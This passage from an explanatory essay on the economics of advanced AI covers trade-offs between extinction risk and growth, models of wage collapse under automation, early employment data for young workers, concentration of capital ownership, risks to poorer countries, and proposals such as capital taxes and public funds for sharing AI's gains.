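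If γ is 1, this takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, but there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies along the way. If γ is 2, people stop using the AI after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a 4% chance that everyone dies. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side falls to 5 and people should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both levels of risk, so the example shows how the answer depends on its inputs but doesn't estimate how dangerous AI is.

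In a second version, people take the risk only once, and consumption then grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. AI may also help them live longer than the 100 years the model assumes without it. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | No health benefit | 8 extra years of life | 100 extra years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 38% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 14% | 34% |
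| 2 | 4.9% | 8.5% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 5.5% | 27% |

Jones gives the results for no health benefit and for 100 extra years of life when γ is 1.01, 2 or 3. The other results come from putting different values into his formula. The row for γ = 1.5 matches the level of risk aversion people show in practice, according to *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*.

Longer lives can justify more risk than extra consumption can, because they offset the risk of death directly, whereas extra consumption soon adds little. If γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 7.1%. But someone who would otherwise die of cancer might reasonably accept some risk of dying because of AI in return for a cure.

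Jones gets the 100 extra years from the simplifying assumption that people have the same 1% chance of dying each year at every age. Halving that chance doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. But actual death rates rise steeply with age, so halving them adds only about eight years. With this smaller gain, the largest acceptable risk at a γ of 2 is 8.5% rather than 29%.

Jones's calculation also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people consider extinction much worse, because nobody would be left to recover or have children. The calculation also compares using AI now with never using it, although waiting might allow researchers to make it safer. Both points favor accepting less risk than the table suggests. In his 2026 article, Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its dangers, since an attacker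 may need to break only one link, such as the financial system.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year for the next decade is worthwhile in most of his scenarios, even if the lives of future generations count for nothing. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Under his central assumptions, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year, but these include a guess that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove. If the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend can be zero.

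## Who would receive the gains?

A hypothetical country produces $500 billion a year and pays 60% of it to workers. If AI doubles output and the labour share falls to 30%, total wages stay at $300 billion while capital income rises from $200 billion to $700 billion. If the population stays the same, GDP per person doubles, but the average income of people who live only on wages does not change. Those who live only on capital receive 3.5 times as much on average.

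Total wages can grow while the labour share falls. If output rose tenfold and the labour share fell from 60% to 12%, total wages would double. They fall only if the labour share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the two factors are almost equal, so total wages barely change. Even unchanged wages could buy less of some things, such as well-placed homes, because richer owners of capital would outbid workers for them.

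### Why wages can rise and then collapse

When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it compete for other work, which lowers wages there. But the machine also makes the task's output cheap and plentiful, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. If machines let bakeries mix ten times as much dough, the bakeries need more people at the ovens.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out which effect wins. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. In their model, production needs many tasks, machines can do the simpler ones, and a machine does as much of such a task as a person. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, then

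output = 1 ÷ (*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²)

wage = output² × (1 − *a*)²

Here *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* is the number of machines per worker. Both results are multiples of what a person produces without machines. The table uses ten machines per worker.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
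| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do 70% of tasks and then fall back to where they started. Beyond about 91%, so few tasks need people that some workers do the same tasks as machines, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. If tasks are harder to substitute, with an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall more steeply, dropping by about 85% before machines can do 91%. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

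The table keeps the number of machines fixed, but people would build more of them, which would make workers scarce again and raise wages. The outcome depends on whether the number of machines grows faster than the range of tasks they can do. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | Assumption about automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise by about 2% a year, like output |
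| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, the inputs imply that wages end up 64% below their starting level while the economy grows 18% a year.

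If some tasks always remain for people, wages can grow forever unless automation is extremely fast. With Korinek and Suh's inputs, long-run wage growth is fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth slows above that rate, and above 18% wages collapse permanently. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate at 1.7% and assume 4% at the start of their fast path, both well below 18%. But the 18% threshold depends on machines producing half their own value each year. If they produced only a third, wages would collapse above about 10%.

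Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Faster research pushes wages up, because better technology makes people as well as machines more productive. After full automation, technology would have to improve 2.8-fold to bring wages back to their starting level, which would take 21 years at 5% a year.

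Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes more hopefully that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. He argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy they would gain nothing by moving, so they must already earn at least as much where they are. But wages would have a ceiling. If an employer can rent the computing power to do a job for $40,000 a year, nobody will pay a person more to do it. As computing power keeps growing and wages do not, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

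The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the table above, the wage after full automation equals the wage of someone working without machines, which is consistent with Restrepo's result. But today's workers do use machines, and in a zone without AI they would have to compete with AI users to rent them. Korinek and Suh's inputs imply that machine rents more than triple, which is why wages fall below today's level. Restrepo says his argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, though he expects AI to expand the supply of others, such as energy. He may eventually be right, but power plants and factories are likely to be scarce over the next twenty years, so his guarantee offers workers little protection during that period.

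Restrepo also shows that the speed of the change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages move smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can cut the wages of a whole profession at once. The rise in computer prices in 2026 suggests a shortage of computing power. But a better algorithm for controlling robots, if it ran on cheap chips, could still put many people out of work suddenly.

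### What has happened to jobs so far

US payroll data show no general loss of jobs to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks language models can most easily do or speed up.

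Young people have done worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed.

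The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with a task. This pattern matches the two opposite effects in the wage models and gives reason to suspect AI rather than a general slowdown. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

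There are also reasons for doubt. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education each occupation requires. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

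Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (2026). In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible. That explanation fits the American data less well, because employment of young Americans in less exposed jobs grew.

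AI has plausibly made it harder for young people to start some careers, but it has not yet visibly reduced overall employment. If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, they may lack experienced staff in ten years, unless AI can do their work by then.

### Who owns the capital?

If more income goes to capital, the distribution of ownership matters more. The richest 1% of American households owned 31.7% of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, about as much as the bottom 90%, according to CBS News. Ownership of stocks and mutual funds is even more concentrated. The poorer half of households hold 1.1% of the total, not counting what pension plans hold for them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

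If the extra $500 billion of capital income in the opening example went to people in proportion to such holdings, the poorer half of the population would receive $1,100 each, compared with $50,000 under an equal split. Pensions would narrow this gap. Homes make up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but they would narrow it less because an ordinary house does not help produce chips or robots.

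Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would make inequality grow without limit unless governments stopped it. Until now, they say, the accumulation of capital has limited the inequality it creates, because as the rich bought more machines, each machine earned less and workers earned more. This would no longer happen if robots could operate the machines.

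The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If nearly all income came from capital, income would be at least as unequal as wealth is now. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

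The gap would then widen because the rich save more and have access to better investments, such as private companies. If capital earns 10% a year, a family that reinvests all its returns would have 6.7 times its original capital after twenty years, while a family that spends half its returns would have 2.7 times. A family with no capital could never catch up, because it would have no wages to save from.

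Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that the labour share is unlikely to reach zero. For that to happen, either machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to keep growing faster than wages forever. The second would require each new machine to earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. AI equipment can lose 30% of its value a year because better models replace it, so if savers want a 3% return, every additional machine must earn 33% of its value a year, however many there already are. Albrecht thinks capital's share could instead rise to 60 or 70% and stop there.

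This is a good objection to the claim that capital would eventually receive everything. It is much less reassuring about the next twenty years, because a capital share of 70% keeps wages flat in the opening example.

Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* doubts that inequality would matter much if machines could make everything people want. It also argues that AI this powerful is unlikely to remain under human control and today's property laws. The first point leaves out how people without wages or capital would pay for what the machines make. The second is a fair criticism of any forecast that reaches into the next century, but changes in property law could favour the rich as easily as the poor.

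Stratechery also predicts that people will keep paying for human work. Trammell's follow-up for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), responds that people have limited time to enjoy services performed by people, and that wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP.

### What poorer countries could lose

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Many of their workers produced little because they lacked modern equipment, so importing machines and methods raised output quickly. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this advantage, because a factory without workers would gain nothing from low wages. A country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital its people already own.

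Office services could lose the advantage sooner, because AI is better at cognitive work than at physical work. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from call centres, and competition from AI cuts their prices by 80%. Even if the call centres keep all their customers, the country loses $8 billion of income a year. If 50 million of its people also get free medical advice and tutoring worth $100 a year each, they gain $5 billion, which leaves the country with a net loss of $3 billion. A similar country that buys call-centre services rather than selling them would gain without this loss of income.

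Before full automation, AI could help poor countries catch up. Where doctors and engineers are scarce, a nurse or a mechanic with a good AI system may do part of their work. Countries that export clothing may also keep their low-wage advantage for longer, since manufacturers are still testing humanoid robots.

A country without much capital could attract foreign investors by offering cheap energy or land, as the Gulf states do with data centres. But most of the profit would go to the owners abroad, and a country that taxed it heavily might lose the investment to a neighbour. Natural resources are unlikely to make up the difference, because they earn only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Trammell and Patel give no estimates for particular countries, and their argument is about full automation,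 so it is more useful for describing a serious long-run risk than for predicting incomes in 2045.

### Ways to share the gains

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel prize winners, signed an open letter warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The letter mentions large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards, and calls for institutions that steer AI to complement people. It is four sentences long and names no specific policy, which probably made it easier for people with very different forecasts to sign.

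Korinek and Lockwood (2026) assess many specific proposals, including taxes on robots and computing, public investment funds, and windfall clauses, which are promises by companies to share extremely large profits.

| Proposal | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Tax on capital or capital income | Owners who cannot easily move their capital abroad, and who keep investing |
| Tax on land and natural resources | Resources that earn enough to pay for the programme |
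| Tax on robots, computing power or tokens | A reliable way to measure their use and to decide which country may tax it |
| Public investment fund | Money to buy shares before they become expensive, and protection from political interference |
| Windfall clause | Companies that commit themselves before the profits arrive, and a way to enforce the promise |
| Cash payments to everyone | A lasting source of money, such as one of those above |

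The government would have to raise the money for cash payments. In the opening example, a 20% tax on capital income would raise $140 billion after output doubles, enough to pay every person $14,000 a year. To bring workers' combined income back to 60% of output, the government would have to take 43% of capital income and give all of it to workers. Bond and Kremens also favour a tax-funded basic income in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (2023).

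A public fund that owned a fifth of the country's capital would receive the same $140 billion without any new tax on investors. But if capital is worth three years of output, buying a fifth of it before the boom would cost $300 billion, or 60% of a year's output. The fund would also have to own the companies that profit from the boom, which could be foreign or closed to public investors.

Trammell and Patel prefer a high, progressive tax on capital, especially on large inheritances. Albrecht objects that workers could pay for it. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If the government takes half of the return, savers will fund only machines that earn at least 10% before tax. Firms then have fewer machines, so workers produce less and earn less. If savers respond this strongly, workers eventually lose more in wages than the tax raises, so even giving them all the revenue would not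 fully compensate them.

That result applies to the long run, in an economy that still needs workers. A tax on existing data centres falls mostly on their owners, at least until the data centres need replacing. And if labour's share of income became very small, workers would have little in wages left to lose. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth, but think limiting inequality justifies it. Land taxes avoid this problem because the supply of land is fixed, but they cannot raise more than the roughly 5% of income that natural resources earn. A flat consumption tax would not discourage saving either, though it would do less than a capital tax to limit the concentration of wealth.

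The timing of a tax matters too. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting a growing resource. If AI capital grew by 18% a year, a dollar left to grow would become $27 after twenty years, so heavy taxes at the start would sacrifice a lot of future revenue. But people who have already lost their jobs would need support sooner. Governments could also slow automation, which Korinek and Suh find could raise wages significantly, but the economy would give up a growing share of output.

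Competition between countries would make capital harder to tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the other country would have twice as much of the capital as the one that raised its tax after about a decade if the return is 5%, but after only a year if the return is 100%. Rich countries could agree on a common tax rate and still keep all the revenue for their own citizens. People in countries with little capital would receive a share only if the revenue also crossed borders, a hope that Trammell and Patel call even more utopian.
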